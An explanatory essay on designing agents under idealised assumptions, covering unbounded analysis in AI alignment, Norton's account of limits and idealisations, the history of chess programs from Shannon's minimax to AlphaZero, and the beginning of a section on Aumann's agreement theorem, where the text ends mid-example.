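# Designing agents under idealised assumptions: when the assumptions can be relaxed and when the design must be replaced

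## What it means to idealise first and relax later

Theorists in decision theory and artificial intelligence often begin by studying a rational agent that could not exist, with unlimited time to compute, beliefs that never conflict and an exactly specified goal. An idealisation is an assumption of this kind, known to be false of any real system and made to simplify a design or a proof. Relaxing it means replacing it with a more realistic one, which theorists usually plan to do once they understand the ideal case. Other sciences use idealisations in much the same way, and Fletcher, Palacios and colleagues, in *Infinite Idealizations in Science*, list perfectly rational agents beside point masses and isolated populations. Some designs lose a little accuracy when an assumption is relaxed, while others lose everything that made them attractive.

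### The ideal agent

A credence is a degree of belief, a number between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). An agent's credences are coherent when they conform to the axioms of probability. If its credence in rain is 0.3, for instance, its credence in no rain must be 0.7. A utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards. The expected utility of an action a is the average utility of its possible outcomes o, with each outcome weighted by the agent's credence that a would lead to it:

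EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

The ideal agent works out this sum for every available action and takes the action with the highest total. Suppose a walker gives a utility of 10 to staying dry with free hands, 8 to carrying an umbrella whatever the weather, and 0 to getting soaked. With a credence of 0.3 in rain, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 = 7. This is less than 8, so the walker should take the umbrella. If the credence falls to 0.1, the expected utility of leaving it at home rises to 9, and the walker should do that instead.

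In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences among gambles satisfy a short list of axioms, one of which rules out circular preferences, the agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility for some utility function. This theorem is a large part of why theorists treat maximising expected utility as a standard of rationality and call preferences that satisfy the axioms coherent.

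An agent with coherent credences about thirty yes-or-no propositions needs, in the general case, a number for each of the little over a billion (2³⁰) possible combinations. Coherence also requires a credence of 1 in every logical truth, however long the proof. The ideal therefore assumes unlimited computation. Every agent that anyone will ever build is bounded, meaning that it has limited time, memory and data.

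### The case for starting with unlimited computation

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue what their designers intend), named and defended the method in *Unbounded analysis*. Unbounded analysis means working out the behaviour of a program that would need a physically impossible amount of computing power to run. An unbounded solution is a fully specified procedure that would solve the problem given that much power. For example, Claude Shannon's 1950 scheme of searching every legal line of play would solve chess. Yudkowsky's main premise is that anyone who cannot solve a problem with infinite computing power certainly cannot solve it with less. He also thinks such a person is confused about what a solution has to do.

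Yudkowsky distinguishes the assumption of unlimited computing power from a second group of simplifications, which he calls unrealism. Under these, the agent may know its environment perfectly, be able to simulate all of it, act in turns while the world stays still, or interact with the world only through sensory inputs and motor outputs. The distinction matters when the assumptions are relaxed, because a bigger computer brings a real machine closer to the ideal of unlimited computation, but the machine is still a physical object that its surroundings can damage or alter.

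In *MIRI's Approach*, Nate Soares (2015) presented this premise as the research policy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He asked readers to imagine a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to the internet and to robotic factories, with the very simple goal of making the universe contain as much diamond (carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms) as possible. He observed that nobody knew how to write a program that would pursue this goal.

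Researchers knew a brute-force method for tasks in which the environment returns a score, provided that the agent cannot tamper with the source of the score. The method treats every computer program up to some length as a hypothesis about what produces its observations. It discards programs that don't match the observations so far, weights the rest by simplicity, and picks the actions for which they predict the highest score. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is the complete specification of such an agent. The method never examines the contents of a hypothesis, because it needs only the predicted score. An agent designed to make diamond receives no such score. It would have to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world, and keep finding them after a discovery in physics changed the model to one of protons, neutrons and electrons. In 2015 nobody knew how to do that, even with unlimited computing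 time. Soares used this contrast to divide the open problems of AI into those that people can solve in principle but not in practice and those that they cannot solve even by brute force. MIRI chose to work on the latter.

Neither writer expected anyone to run an unbounded solution. Soares compared the hoped-for results with probability theory. Nobody builds a perfect Bayesian reasoner (one that updates every credence exactly as the probability axioms require), yet engineers can use the theory to state what a learning program assumes and prove bounds on its errors. A year later, in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, a reply to reviewers of MIRI's papers, Soares (2016) described the programme as starting from ideal methods of induction and "working inwards". He added that practical designers have reason to care, because a heuristic that approximates something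 that would not work probably won't work too well either.

Yudkowsky's other reasons for idealising first are more modest. An author who gives an exact specification can't answer every criticism with "that isn't what I meant", and the publication of AIXI had this effect on arguments about what a reward-maximising agent would do. Very capable agents may also behave more like the ideal and less like their particular algorithms, just as modern chess programs now look to a human onlooker as if they simply play good moves. He acknowledged that nobody can run the code, so mistakes that a test would expose are more likely to survive.

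In *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment* (2020), John Wentworth argued that computing power and data are growing so fast that alignment researchers should treat them as unlimited. He compared them to petrol stations on a drive from New York to Los Angeles, which a driver can ignore when planning the route because they are everywhere. In an electric car, the driver would have to plan the whole trip around charging points. On this view, the hard parts of alignment are those that would remain even with unlimited computing power and data.

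He gave the logic in the comments. Let S be the set of procedures that solve a problem within real limits on data and computation, and T the set that solve it without those limits. Every procedure in S is also in T, because a procedure doesn't have to use the extra resources. Removing the limits therefore cannot make the problem harder, and if T is empty, so is S. Wentworth, like most computer scientists, calls removing the limits "relaxing the problem". Relaxing an assumption does the opposite, because it puts a realistic limit back, so "removing a constraint" is the less confusing name.

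### What the argument leaves open

Because S is contained in T, the project is hopeless if T is empty. But a solution in T doesn't guarantee that S contains any solution, let alone a similar one. A procedure found with the limits lifted may work only because it uses a resource that a real machine lacks.

The inclusion also doesn't show that people will find solutions sooner by searching the larger set. Jacob Cannell, commenting on Soares's post, suggested that vast computing power could make the problem harder, because a designer who has it will naturally extrapolate the world far into the future, where the model branches so much that defining a sensible goal over it becomes almost impossible. Soares replied that with too much computing power "you can always just... not use it". This is logically correct, and it is the same point as Wentworth's inclusion. Kaj Sotala then made a stronger objection,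 that the extra power might not make the problem harder, but assuming it is available could draw researchers' attention to the wrong places.

Sotala's example was the diamond problem. An agent like AIXI can use a single model of the world at the finest level of detail, and the question of what happens when the one true model turns out to contain no carbon atoms makes sense only for such an agent. A bounded agent would keep several models, coarse and fine, and switch between them as the task required. Its designers would instead have to work out how to keep "carbon atom" in the coarse model attached to the right arrangement of particles in the fine one. Sotala's objection is about how research goes, so answering it would take evidence from the history of particular cases rather than the fact that one set includes another.

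Cannell also had a broader complaint, that Soares was applying the standards of an older computer science, with its exact solutions, to a field that resembles computer graphics, where engineers accumulate special-case approximations and judge them by experiment. Soares denied that he was looking for exact solutions, noting that even AIXI only guesses at its environment. He argued that the builders of 1970s expert systems, programs that reasoned from databases of hand-written rules, could also have claimed that the real world permits nothing better than ad hoc rules. They would have been wrong, because Judea Pearl and others later formalised reasoning with networks of probabilities, which made a whole class of those rules obsolete. Cannell answered that Pearl's networks had displaced expert systems in only a few areas, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks were displacing them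 elsewhere.

Developments since then have supported Cannell on engineering practice, because the strongest AI systems are large trained neural networks that nobody derived from a brute-force specification. Soares had a separate concern, which was whether people understand such systems well enough to trust them. David Krueger noted in the same thread that researchers understood the training methods fairly well but barely understood the solutions those methods find.

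An idealised procedure can also have problems of its own, even with infinite resources. John Maxwell raised this with Wentworth, using the example of the "malign universal prior". Solomonoff induction, the brute-force predictor inside AIXI, uses programs as hypotheses, and the worry is that some of them would contain agents who shape their predictions to manipulate whoever relies on them. No existing algorithm has this fault, which appears only in the limit. Wentworth conceded that his post had not stressed the point enough. A problem is not hard just because one infinite algorithm runs into it, since a designer with unlimited resources can use something else. A good candidate for a hard problem is one that nobody knows how to solve by any method, even with infinite data and computation. This test is stricter than the one in the post, which asks what would go wrong if Solomonoff induction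 did the system's world-modelling. The post's question helps identify problems that might be hard, but it cannot establish that they are.

The inclusion also assumes that lifting the limits changes only what the solver may use. An anonymous commenter on Soares's post described a case in which lifting them also makes the problem harder. If two agents with effectively infinite computing power must each reason about the other, neither can do it, because each faces an opponent whose computations it cannot exhaust. The commenter advised assuming finite resources from the start and treating the infinite case as the limit of finite ones.

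### When the limit misleads

Taking limits is safer than starting at infinity, but it can also go wrong, in ways that philosophers of physics have described. Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, distinguishes approximations from idealisations, which scientists tend to conflate. An approximation is an inexact description of the system under study. An idealisation, in Norton's narrower sense, is a second system, real or fictitious, some of whose properties inexactly describe the first.

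Consider a body of unit mass that falls from rest through a thin medium with friction coefficient k. Its speed after time t is

v(t) = (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)) = gt − gkt²/2 + gk²t³/6 − …

When k is small, the first term, gt, is a very close approximation to the speed early in the fall. It is also the exact speed of a body falling in a vacuum, so a physicist can turn the approximation into an idealisation by introducing the fall in a vacuum as a fictitious second system. The neglected terms give the size of the error. With k at 0.1 per second, gt is about 5% too high after one second and 58% too high after ten.

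Promotion does not always succeed. For example, an exponential law describes the growth of a bacterial colony only approximately, because bacteria come in whole numbers. The fractional error shrinks as the colony grows, but the law still fails to describe an infinite colony, because with an infinite population the equation reduces to "infinity = infinity".

To see what can go wrong, Norton distinguishes two things in any series of growing systems. The limit property is the value that a given property approaches along the series. The limit system is the system at the end of the series, if there is one. Three shapes show how the limit property can fail to be a property of the limit system.

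A capsule of radius 1 consists of a cylinder of length a with a half-sphere on each end. Its surface area is 2πa + 4π and its volume is πa + 4π/3. The ratio of surface area to volume is 2.12 when a is 10 and 2.01 when a is 100, and it tends to 2 as a grows. The limit system, an infinite cylinder of radius 1, also has a ratio of 2, so in this case we can learn something true about long capsules by studying the infinite cylinder.

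As a sphere's radius r grows without bound, its ratio of surface area to volume, 3/r, tends to 0, but there is no limit system. An infinitely large sphere would consist of points infinitely far from its centre, and no such points exist.

The last shape is an ellipsoid, made by stretching a sphere of radius 1 along one axis until it extends a distance a on either side of the centre. Its equation is x²/a² + y² + z² = 1. As a grows without limit, the first term vanishes and leaves y² + z² = 1, the equation of the same infinite cylinder as before, whose ratio of surface area to volume is 2. But the ellipsoid's volume is 4πa/3 and its surface area approaches π²a, so its ratio tends to π²a ÷ (4πa/3) = 3π/4, or about 2.36, and never reaches 2. The ratio is already 2.37 when a is 10.

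The infinite cylinder gives a ratio 15% too low for every very long ellipsoid because the ellipsoid tapers. At a distance x from the centre, its radius is √(1 − x²/a²). If x is fixed and a grows, the radius there tends to 1, so the ellipsoid around that point comes to look like part of a cylinder. But halfway to the tip, the radius is √(3/4), about 0.87, however long the ellipsoid is. The ratio depends on the whole length, most of which never becomes cylindrical.

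A theorem about an agent with infinite computing power establishes a property of that idealised agent only. Real agents may approach it as their computing power grows and still lack the property, so we need to establish how the property changes with increasing but finite computing power. Norton's physical examples show how large the difference between the finite and infinite cases can be. Any finite chain of masses joined by springs conserves energy, but an infinite chain can start moving spontaneously from rest.

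One of the reviewers Soares replied to in 2016 found a similar gap in a MIRI paper on reasoning about mathematics. The paper's guarantee covered only what the system would eventually believe. With finite computation, the system could still be certain of a claim it had not proved, as long as more computation would correct the mistake. Soares answered that the research used simple models to fill the most basic gaps in the understanding of good reasoning. That is a fair account of the research's purpose, but the guarantee still does not cover a system with finite computation.

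A limit can be useful even when no limit system exists. Fletcher (2018), in *Minimal Approximations and Norton's Dome*, argues that an approximation with no consistent system behind it can offer the same advantages as a minimal model, one that keeps only the essential features of its target. In the ellipsoid example, 3π/4 describes long ellipsoids very well, even though no infinite shape has that value.

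### Signs of a bad idealisation

Yudkowsky describes two ways in which an unbounded analysis can fail before anyone tries to make it realistic. In one, the theorist hides the difficulty in a term that nobody knows how to compute. The known unbounded design for a reward-maximising agent assumes that nothing in the world can affect the agent's hardware. Nobody has an unbounded solution without that assumption, when the agent could take a drug or let an anvil fall on its own head. A theorist might reply that the agent adds up the usual expected rewards "plus" a term for the expected utility of everything that alters or destroys its hardware, but this gives no method for calculating the new term. Yudkowsky's test is whether the theorist could write pseudocode that would run on an impossibly large computer. A chess theory built around a symbol for the "ideal goodness" of a move fails this test.

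In the other failure, the program exists, but the simplification has removed the interesting question. Yudkowsky's example is an agent that must decide whether to build a successor with the same goals. If the agent can simulate the successor exactly, the decision becomes trivial, since it can look up everything the successor will do. But an agent must be larger than any agent it simulates in full, so this solution covers only successors weaker than their makers, whereas the aim was to understand agents that improve themselves. Yudkowsky recommends stating what the simplification removed and making it a new requirement. In this case, the agent must be able to approve a successor whose exact actions it cannot predict. With that requirement added, researchers did not know how to build the agent even with unlimited time to search for proofs. He took this as a sign that the revised problem still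 contained something worth solving. He says that a paper with either failure will have been too easy to write.

### Degrade, repair or replace

An idealisation can avoid both failures and still relax badly. On the standard account, which Ernan McMullin gave in 1985, physicists improve an idealised model by gradually adding back the complexities it left out. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, defend a looser version of this account. They argue that no model ever gets back to a full description of the world, and that it is enough to show that the idealised model is close, in the respects that matter for the purpose, to a more realistic model.

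The mildest outcome is that the design performs worse by a known amount. The formula gt is an example, because it stays unchanged and the user knows roughly how wrong it will be and when. For an agent, the natural measure of this loss is the gap between the expected value it achieves and the best achievable. An agent is ε-optimal when that gap is at most ε. An ε-optimality result is most useful when it also shows how fast ε falls as the agent gets more time, memory or data.

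Other designs need repair with a new part. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, assumes that the particles of a gas take up no room and exert no forces on one another. Johannes van der Waals replaced it with

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

where a measures the attraction between particles and b their volume. The old law reappears when a and b go to zero, so the repair also shows where the old law was safe to use, namely at low pressure and high temperature. The new equation is still wrong in detail, but it predicts that gases condense into liquids, which the ideal law does not.

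Some designs have to be replaced. In Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom, the electron followed a definite orbit and obeyed Newton's mechanics. Arnold Sommerfeld relaxed the Newtonian assumption by adding relativity, and the improved model correctly predicted fine details of hydrogen's spectrum. Physicists still abandoned the model, so success in relaxing one assumption had not shown that the others could be relaxed too.

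Luo and Chua describe two further ways in which gradual relaxation can fail. The assumptions may be so interdependent that nobody can relax one without changing the others, or the result may change abruptly even when a single assumption is varied smoothly. For example, as physicists shrink the cosmological constant, which curves empty space, towards zero, the energy does not approach its value for flat space.

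Which of the three outcomes applies depends on which assumption changed, how we measure the loss, whether the loss shrinks as resources grow, and how much of the original design is still used. The last factor requires judgement. Van der Waals kept the form of the ideal gas equation and added two constants, which almost anyone would call a repair. But if an engineer keeps an ideal agent's definition of success and discards its whole procedure for achieving it, people can reasonably disagree about whether the original design has been kept.

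## Chess: from exhaustive search to programs that win

Defenders of unbounded analysis cite chess more often than any other case. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a perfect player that nobody could run, and in 1997 a computer beat the world champion. Chess suits the method unusually well because the rules are completely known, every game ends, and the main assumption designers had to give up was unlimited computation.

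### Poe and the chess-playing Turk

In 1769 Baron Kempelen built a mechanical figure of a Turk that appeared to play chess, and Johann Maelzel later exhibited it in the United States. In *Maelzel's Chess-Player* (1836), Edgar Allan Poe correctly argued that a person must be hiding inside, but he based this partly on the claim that no machine could play chess. He compared the Turk with Charles Babbage's calculating engine. Wheels and gears can carry out a calculation, he argued, because the data determine the first step and each step determines the next. In chess, no move follows necessarily from the one before, and the opponent's choices would upset any sequence built into the machine.

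Poe was right that the possible continuations multiply with every move. But a machine can follow a rule that gives a reply to whatever its opponent does, without predicting the opponent's moves, and that rule can be as fixed as long division. Leonardo Torres y Quevedo built such a machine in 1914. It played a king and rook against a lone king and forced checkmate however its human opponent defended.

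Poe's second argument, in the full essay reprinted in *The Works of Edgar Allan Poe, Volume 4*, is that the Turk occasionally lost, whereas a pure machine "would always win". He reasoned that once an inventor had found the principle by which a machine could play one game, extending that principle would let it win every game. Shannon called this a non sequitur, because a machine that wins sometimes may be far easier to design than one that wins always.

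Some readers have defended Poe by saying that he meant perfect play, which no machine has yet achieved. But he used the comparison with Babbage's engine to rule out mechanical chess of any quality, so the defence doesn't apply to that argument. It does reveal the mistake in his second argument, where he treated good play and optimal play as the same thing. Anyone who starts from an ideal player risks the same mistake, because a description of perfect play doesn't explain what it is to play fairly well.

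### Shannon's two players

Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, started from a result in game theory. Because chess involves no chance after the players have drawn colours, and both players can see everything, every position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw if both sides play as well as possible. To find out which, a machine could list every legal move, every reply to it, and so on to the end of every possible game, and then work backwards using the minimax rule. Under this rule, a position's value to White is the maximum value among the positions one move later if it is White's turn, and the minimum if it is Black's.

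Shannon took 30 legal moves as typical in a position, which gives about 10³ possibilities for one move by each side and 10¹²⁰ variations for a game of forty moves each. He wrote that a machine checking one variation per microsecond would need over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move, though his figures imply about 10¹⁰⁶. He also considered a dictionary that gave the correct move for every position, but it would need roughly 10⁴³ entries.

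He therefore gave up on perfect play and aimed at a skilful game, comparable to that of a good human player. His practical machine would look only a few moves ahead and then score the positions it reached with an evaluation function, a formula that estimates how good a position is. In the example he offered, each side gets a total and Black's is subtracted from White's:

f = White's total − Black's total

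A queen adds 9 points to its owner's total, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. The king adds 200, so losing it outweighs everything else. Each pawn weakness (doubled, backward or isolated) subtracts half a point, and each legal move adds a tenth of a point. If White is a knight ahead and has four more legal moves, and everything else is equal, the score is 3.4. The weights for the pieces came from the maxims of chess players, and Shannon described the half point and the tenth as his own rough estimates.

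This formula, f, has a more or less continuous range, whereas an exact evaluation would take only three values, for win, draw and loss. Shannon thought the range should be continuous because a fallible player needs to know whether a win will be easy or hard. Players who never make mistakes don't need this information, since for them the smallest winning advantage is as good as mate in one. He imagined two such players surveying the pieces, after which one resigns or they agree a draw without moving. Shannon kept the look-ahead from the exhaustive search and added an evaluation function based on human experience.

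Evaluating positions with f also introduced a new kind of error. If White captures a queen and the search stops there, f scores White as nine points ahead, even if Black is about to recapture. Shannon proposed a selective program, which he called type B, that would follow exchanges and checks until the position was quiet and ignore most unpromising moves. He cited an experiment by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot in which a chess master chose a move after considering just 44 positions. A type A program, which examines every variation to a fixed depth, would need about 10⁹ evaluations to look three moves ahead for each side. At a million evaluations a second, that would take more than 16 minutes per move.

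### Searching less without losing anything

A type A program can skip most of those evaluations and still choose the same move. Shannon gives a small example in which White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, making nine positions to evaluate. Black's best replies leave White with a score of +1 after the first move, −7 after the second and −6 after the third, so White should play the first.

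Suppose the program evaluates all three replies to the first move and finds that the move is worth +1. The first reply it tries to the second move leaves White with −7. Black could choose that reply, so the second move is worth at most −7. This is already worse than the first move, so the program can ignore the other two replies. If it also tries the −6 reply to the third move first, it evaluates five positions instead of nine.

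This is alpha-beta pruning, and researchers have known since 1958 that minimax searches can be pruned this way. Alpha and beta are the scores that each side can already guarantee, and the program abandons a line as soon as one side would avoid it. How many positions the program can skip depends on the order in which it examines the moves. If the program in the example had examined the move worth −7 first, then the one worth −6, and the best move last, it would have had to evaluate all nine positions.

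With b moves in every position and a search n moves deep (counting each player's moves separately), a full search evaluates bⁿ final positions. The Chessprogramming wiki credits Michael Levin with stating in 1961 that, if the program always considers the best move first, the number falls to

b^⌈n/2⌉ + b^⌊n/2⌋ − 1

where the brackets mean rounding n/2 up and down. At 35 moves per position and depth 6, the full search evaluates 1,838,265,625 final positions and the best case only 85,749. Put differently, a perfectly ordered search to depth 12 costs only about twice as much as a full search to depth 6.

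A program that already knew the best move would not need to search, but a rough guess is enough to bring alpha-beta pruning close to its best case. *Best-Case Analysis of Alpha-Beta Pruning* recommends sorting moves by their evaluation scores, and notes that the best case then matches usual behaviour reasonably well. A bad guess about the order slows the search without changing its answer. Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994), in *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*, collected reports of chess programs that searched between 1.2 and 2.2 times the supposed minimum. In their own tests of chess, checkers and Othello programs, when a cut-off was possible, the first move tried produced it over 90% of the time, except near the bottom of the tree.

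Plaat and colleagues also found that the formula for the supposed minimum rested on idealised assumptions, namely that every position has the same number of moves and that only one sequence of moves leads to it. In chess, different orders of the same moves often lead to the same position, and a program that stores its earlier results can reuse them. At depth 9, this made the minimal search about four times smaller. A program may also miss a quicker way to refute a bad move. When Plaat and colleagues allowed for both effects, they found that programs reputed to be almost perfectly efficient had considerable room to improve.

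Alpha-beta returns the same value as a full minimax search to the same depth, but examines only about the square root of the number of positions. The square root of 10¹²⁰ is still 10⁶⁰, so every program had to stop early and estimate the value of positions with an evaluation function. Any difference from perfect play had to come from those estimates.

### When deeper search gives worse decisions

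Programmers assumed that this difference would shrink as the search went deeper. Around 1980, Dana Nau and Don Beal independently found mathematical models in which it grows. In *Pathology on Game Trees* (1980), Nau proved that there are infinitely many game trees on which deeper search makes decisions more and more random, as long as the search doesn't reach the end of the game.

In the simplest of Nau's trees, every position has two moves. In a winning position, one move keeps the win and the other loses it, and in a losing position both moves lose. Suppose that the evaluation function mistakes a win for a loss, or a loss for a win, one time in ten, and that its errors are independent. A player in a winning position then chooses correctly 90% of the time when searching one move deep, 83% at three moves, 73% at five and 57% at nine, compared with 50% when choosing at random. In the general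 version of the tree, a winning position has m good moves and n bad ones. For almost every pattern of errors, the chance of a correct choice tends to m/(m + n) as the search deepens, the same as the chance of picking a good move at random.

This happens because minimax selects extreme values, some of which are extreme only because they are wrong. Consider a lost position with 35 moves, all of them losing. If each move has an independent 10% chance of looking like a win, the chance that at least one does is about 97%, and taking the maximum then scores the position as a win. Nau explained that over many levels, all the moves available to a player become increasingly likely to receive the same score, so the program has to choose among them at random.

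In these games, a search to the very end is always right, but searches that stop short of the end approach guesswork as they get deeper. As with Norton's ellipsoids, the accuracy of the completed search differs from the accuracy that the unfinished searches approach. A proof that exhaustive minimax plays perfectly therefore does not show that a partial search with an imperfect evaluation will play well.

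Yet chess programs did play better when they searched deeper. Zuckerman and colleagues note that this was almost always true of algorithms for all popular games. Nau had said from the start that chess and checkers appeared not to have the problem, and researchers have proposed several reasons why.

Luštrek (2008), in *Pathology in heuristic search*, traced the pathology to how the models represent error. He replaced Beal's wins and losses with real numbers and added random noise to the evaluation, which made mistakes more likely in close positions than in hopeless ones. Each move changes a position's value by a limited amount. If the current position is level, many positions several moves later are clearly won or lost, and the noise seldom changes which side appears to be winning. This was enough to remove the pathology. It returned when the evaluation could take only a few values, and it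 became more likely with more moves per position.

Nearby positions in chess also tend to be similar in strength, whereas in the models that show pathology their strengths are unrelated. Luštrek found that building a chess-like similarity into a model also prevented pathology. Pearl calculated that in one class of games the evaluation error would have to fall by more than half with each extra level of search to avoid pathology, but that pathology disappeared if some lines of play ended early. Chess has many early endings, and a search that reaches checkmate needs no estimate. *On Game Graph Structure and Its Influence on Pathology* (Nau, 1983) found that one pathological class of games was no longer pathological when players could reach the same position by several routes, as they can in chess.

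Any of these features might be enough to prevent pathology, so it is hard to say how much each contributes in real chess. Thirty years after pathology was discovered, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, still treated the factors' relative importance as an open question. Their experiments also found pathological situations in two chess endgames, so chess is not entirely free of it. The claim that more computation brings a chess program closer to perfect play is a well-supported generalisation, but it depends on features of the game that don't appear in the minimax rule.

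### Deep Blue, and why the recipe failed in Go

According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon* page, Shannon and other early programmers preferred type B programs, which remained the most popular until the 1970s, when faster computers and efficient pruning let type A programs overtake them. At the 1980 world championship in Linz, Belle, which had special chess hardware, tied with Chaos, one of the last highly selective programs, and won the playoff convincingly. *Computer Chess and Search* describes this as perhaps the best evidence until then that deeper search could make up for missing knowledge, though one playoff is a small sample.

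IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, by 3½ to 2½ in May 1997. Its designers, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, reported in *Deep Blue* (2002) that it examined between 100 and 200 million positions a second, at least a hundred times the rate that Shannon had called very optimistic. Like the program Shannon had proposed, it searched ahead, followed forcing lines well beyond the basic depth, and scored positions with an evaluation function. The search used alpha-beta, and the evaluation function had about 8,000 features, some of which the team tuned by hand with advice from grandmasters.

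The same recipe produced very weak programs for Go, in which two players place stones on a 19 × 19 board to surround territory. In 1998 Martin Müller, a strong amateur, gave one of the best programs a head start of 29 stones and still won. Evaluation was a greater obstacle than the number of legal moves, which people often blame. With about 250 legal moves in a typical position, a perfectly ordered alpha-beta search to depth 6 would need only about 31 million evaluations, fewer than Deep Blue performed in a second. Counting the pieces gives a decent first estimate in chess, but Go stones are all alike, and a group's value depends on whether it will survive, which may not become clear until fifty moves later. Nobody could write a formula to estimate this quickly and well.

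In 2006 Rémi Coulom and others found a way to do without the formula. In Monte Carlo tree search, the program plays out many games from the current position to the end, at first with more or less random moves, and records who wins. It then spends more of its simulations on the moves that have done well. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári (2006), in *Bandit Based Monte-Carlo Planning*, proposed choosing the move with the largest value of

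w/n + c√(ln N / n)

where w is the number of wins in the n simulations that began with that move, N is the number of simulations from the position, and c sets how much the program explores. Suppose that c is 1, one move has won 60 simulations out of 100, and another has won 5 out of 10. The first scores 0.82 and the second 1.19, so the program tries the second again, because it knows less about it.

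Shannon's practical machine kept the assumption of best play but stopped searching before the end of the game. Monte Carlo search instead plays simulated games through to a real result, but with poor players. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that its choice of move nevertheless approaches the minimax choice as the number of simulations grows. By itself this guarantee is weak, because Pierre-Arnaud Coquelin and Rémi Munos showed in 2007 that on some trees the number of simulations needed is a tower of exponentials that gets taller as the tree gets deeper. Go programs using Monte Carlo search still improved rapidly, reaching the level of strong amateurs.

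### Learned evaluation

Shannon considered his machine's chief weakness to be that it could not learn from its mistakes. He suggested a higher-level program that would adjust the evaluation function according to the results of past games, but thought the available methods were not very practical. Sixty-six years later AlphaGo, a program by the company DeepMind, defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. It used neural networks trained on human games and on games against itself.

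Its successor AlphaZero started with only the rules. David Silver and colleagues (2018), in *A General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm that Masters Chess, Shogi, and Go through Self-Play*, trained a single network to give a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result from any position. A form of Monte Carlo tree search uses the probabilities to choose which moves to explore, and uses the estimate instead of playing random moves to the end of the game. After each game against itself, the program adjusts its estimates towards the actual result and its probabilities towards the moves that the search favoured. A better network therefore makes the search stronger, which gives the network better targets to learn from. Such learning can be unstable, because the estimates diverge under some methods. In a match of 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, then the leading conventional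 program, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6 while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second.

AlphaZero's search averages the estimates below a move instead of taking strict minimax values. Silver and colleagues suggested that averaging lets the network's errors cancel, whereas alpha-beta passes the largest errors up to the root. Passing errors up in this way is the mechanism behind Nau's pathology. Stockfish's later history counts against this as a general explanation. Its developers added a small, fast neural network as the evaluation function in 2020 and had removed the last of the handwritten evaluation by 2024, but they kept alpha-beta. With this combination, Stockfish has remained the strongest engine in 2025 and 2026, usually ahead of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method. Both are far stronger than any human player.

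A good enough evaluation makes deep search unnecessary in principle. Shannon pointed out that in the game of Nim, where players take matches from piles, a simple formula identifies every winning position, so a machine can play perfectly by looking one move ahead. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Anian Ruoss and colleagues (2024) tried to approximate such an evaluation for chess. They trained a network of 270 million parameters to predict the scores Stockfish gave to legal moves in positions from 10 million human games. The network played the move with the highest predicted score. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, but did less well against other programs.

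The network also had a weakness that recalls Shannon's two infallible players. It predicted the chance of winning, and in overwhelming positions several moves all had a chance close to 100%, so it could keep making aimless moves without giving checkmate. Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose the move in those cases. Their result shows that a program can play very well without searching during the game, but search was still needed for training, because Stockfish had searched to produce the scores from which the network learned.

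### How much came from the ideal

Computer chess developed in a less orderly way than Yudkowsky's account suggests. In his reading, Poe lacked the idea of a search tree, Shannon had it, and practical programs needed further insights but could not have come first. Yet Torres y Quevedo's machine won its endgame with explicit rules and no search. Shannon took the minimax solution from von Neumann and Morgenstern's work on game theory, and he devoted most of his paper to a machine that would not use it in full. His evaluation function came from chess manuals and his selective search from a psychologist's study of chess masters. Later improvements had equally mixed origins. Monte Carlo search took its formula from the statistics of slot machines, and AlphaZero's training came from work on learning by trial and error.

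Deep Blue, AlphaZero and Stockfish all keep parts of the ideal. They judge a move by the positions it leads to, assuming the opponent will reply well, and they count wins, draws and losses as the rules do. Without a definition of the minimax value, nobody could have proved that alpha-beta pruning preserves that value, or that Monte Carlo search approaches the right move. I think the unbounded solution did guide the practical one for these two search methods.

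Exhaustive search gave much less guidance on choosing an evaluation function. It solves Go in exactly the same way as chess, yet AlphaGo's victory came 19 years after Deep Blue's. Go took longer because people were worse at estimating the value of an unfinished game of Go than of chess. The ideal player never needs such an estimate, because it searches every line of play to the end.

Nobody can measure how far the best engines are from perfect play, except in positions with few pieces. Programmers have worked backwards from checkmate to build tables of perfect play for every position with seven pieces or fewer, a small portion of Shannon's dictionary, and can count an engine's mistakes in those positions exactly. For checkers, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues combined similar tables with a pruned search and proved in 2007 that perfect play from the start leads to a draw. Nobody has proved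 what result perfect play leads to in chess. Ratings show that engines keep beating their predecessors, but they measure strength against other players rather than distance from perfect play.

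## Agreement between ideal reasoners: from exact to approximate agreement

The distance between two people's estimates of the same probability is the difference between two numbers, so it is much easier to measure than a chess engine's distance from perfect play. In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that this difference must be zero for ideal reasoners who know enough about each other's estimates. Computer scientists have since worked out what happens when the reasoners aim only for approximate agreement, talk for a limited time and have limited computing power.

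### Aumann's theorem

A prior is the set of credences an agent has before getting any evidence, and a posterior is its credence in an event after taking its evidence into account. Two agents have a common prior if they would have the same credences given the same information. A fact is common knowledge between them if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two agents have a common prior and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal, even if the agents have different evidence.

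Two agents can know each other's posteriors and still disagree. Aumann showed this with an example of four equally likely states, which we can treat as cards numbered 1 to 4. Someone draws a card, and Alice and Bob each estimate the probability that it is a 1 or a 4. Alice learns whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), and Bob learns only whether it is the 4.

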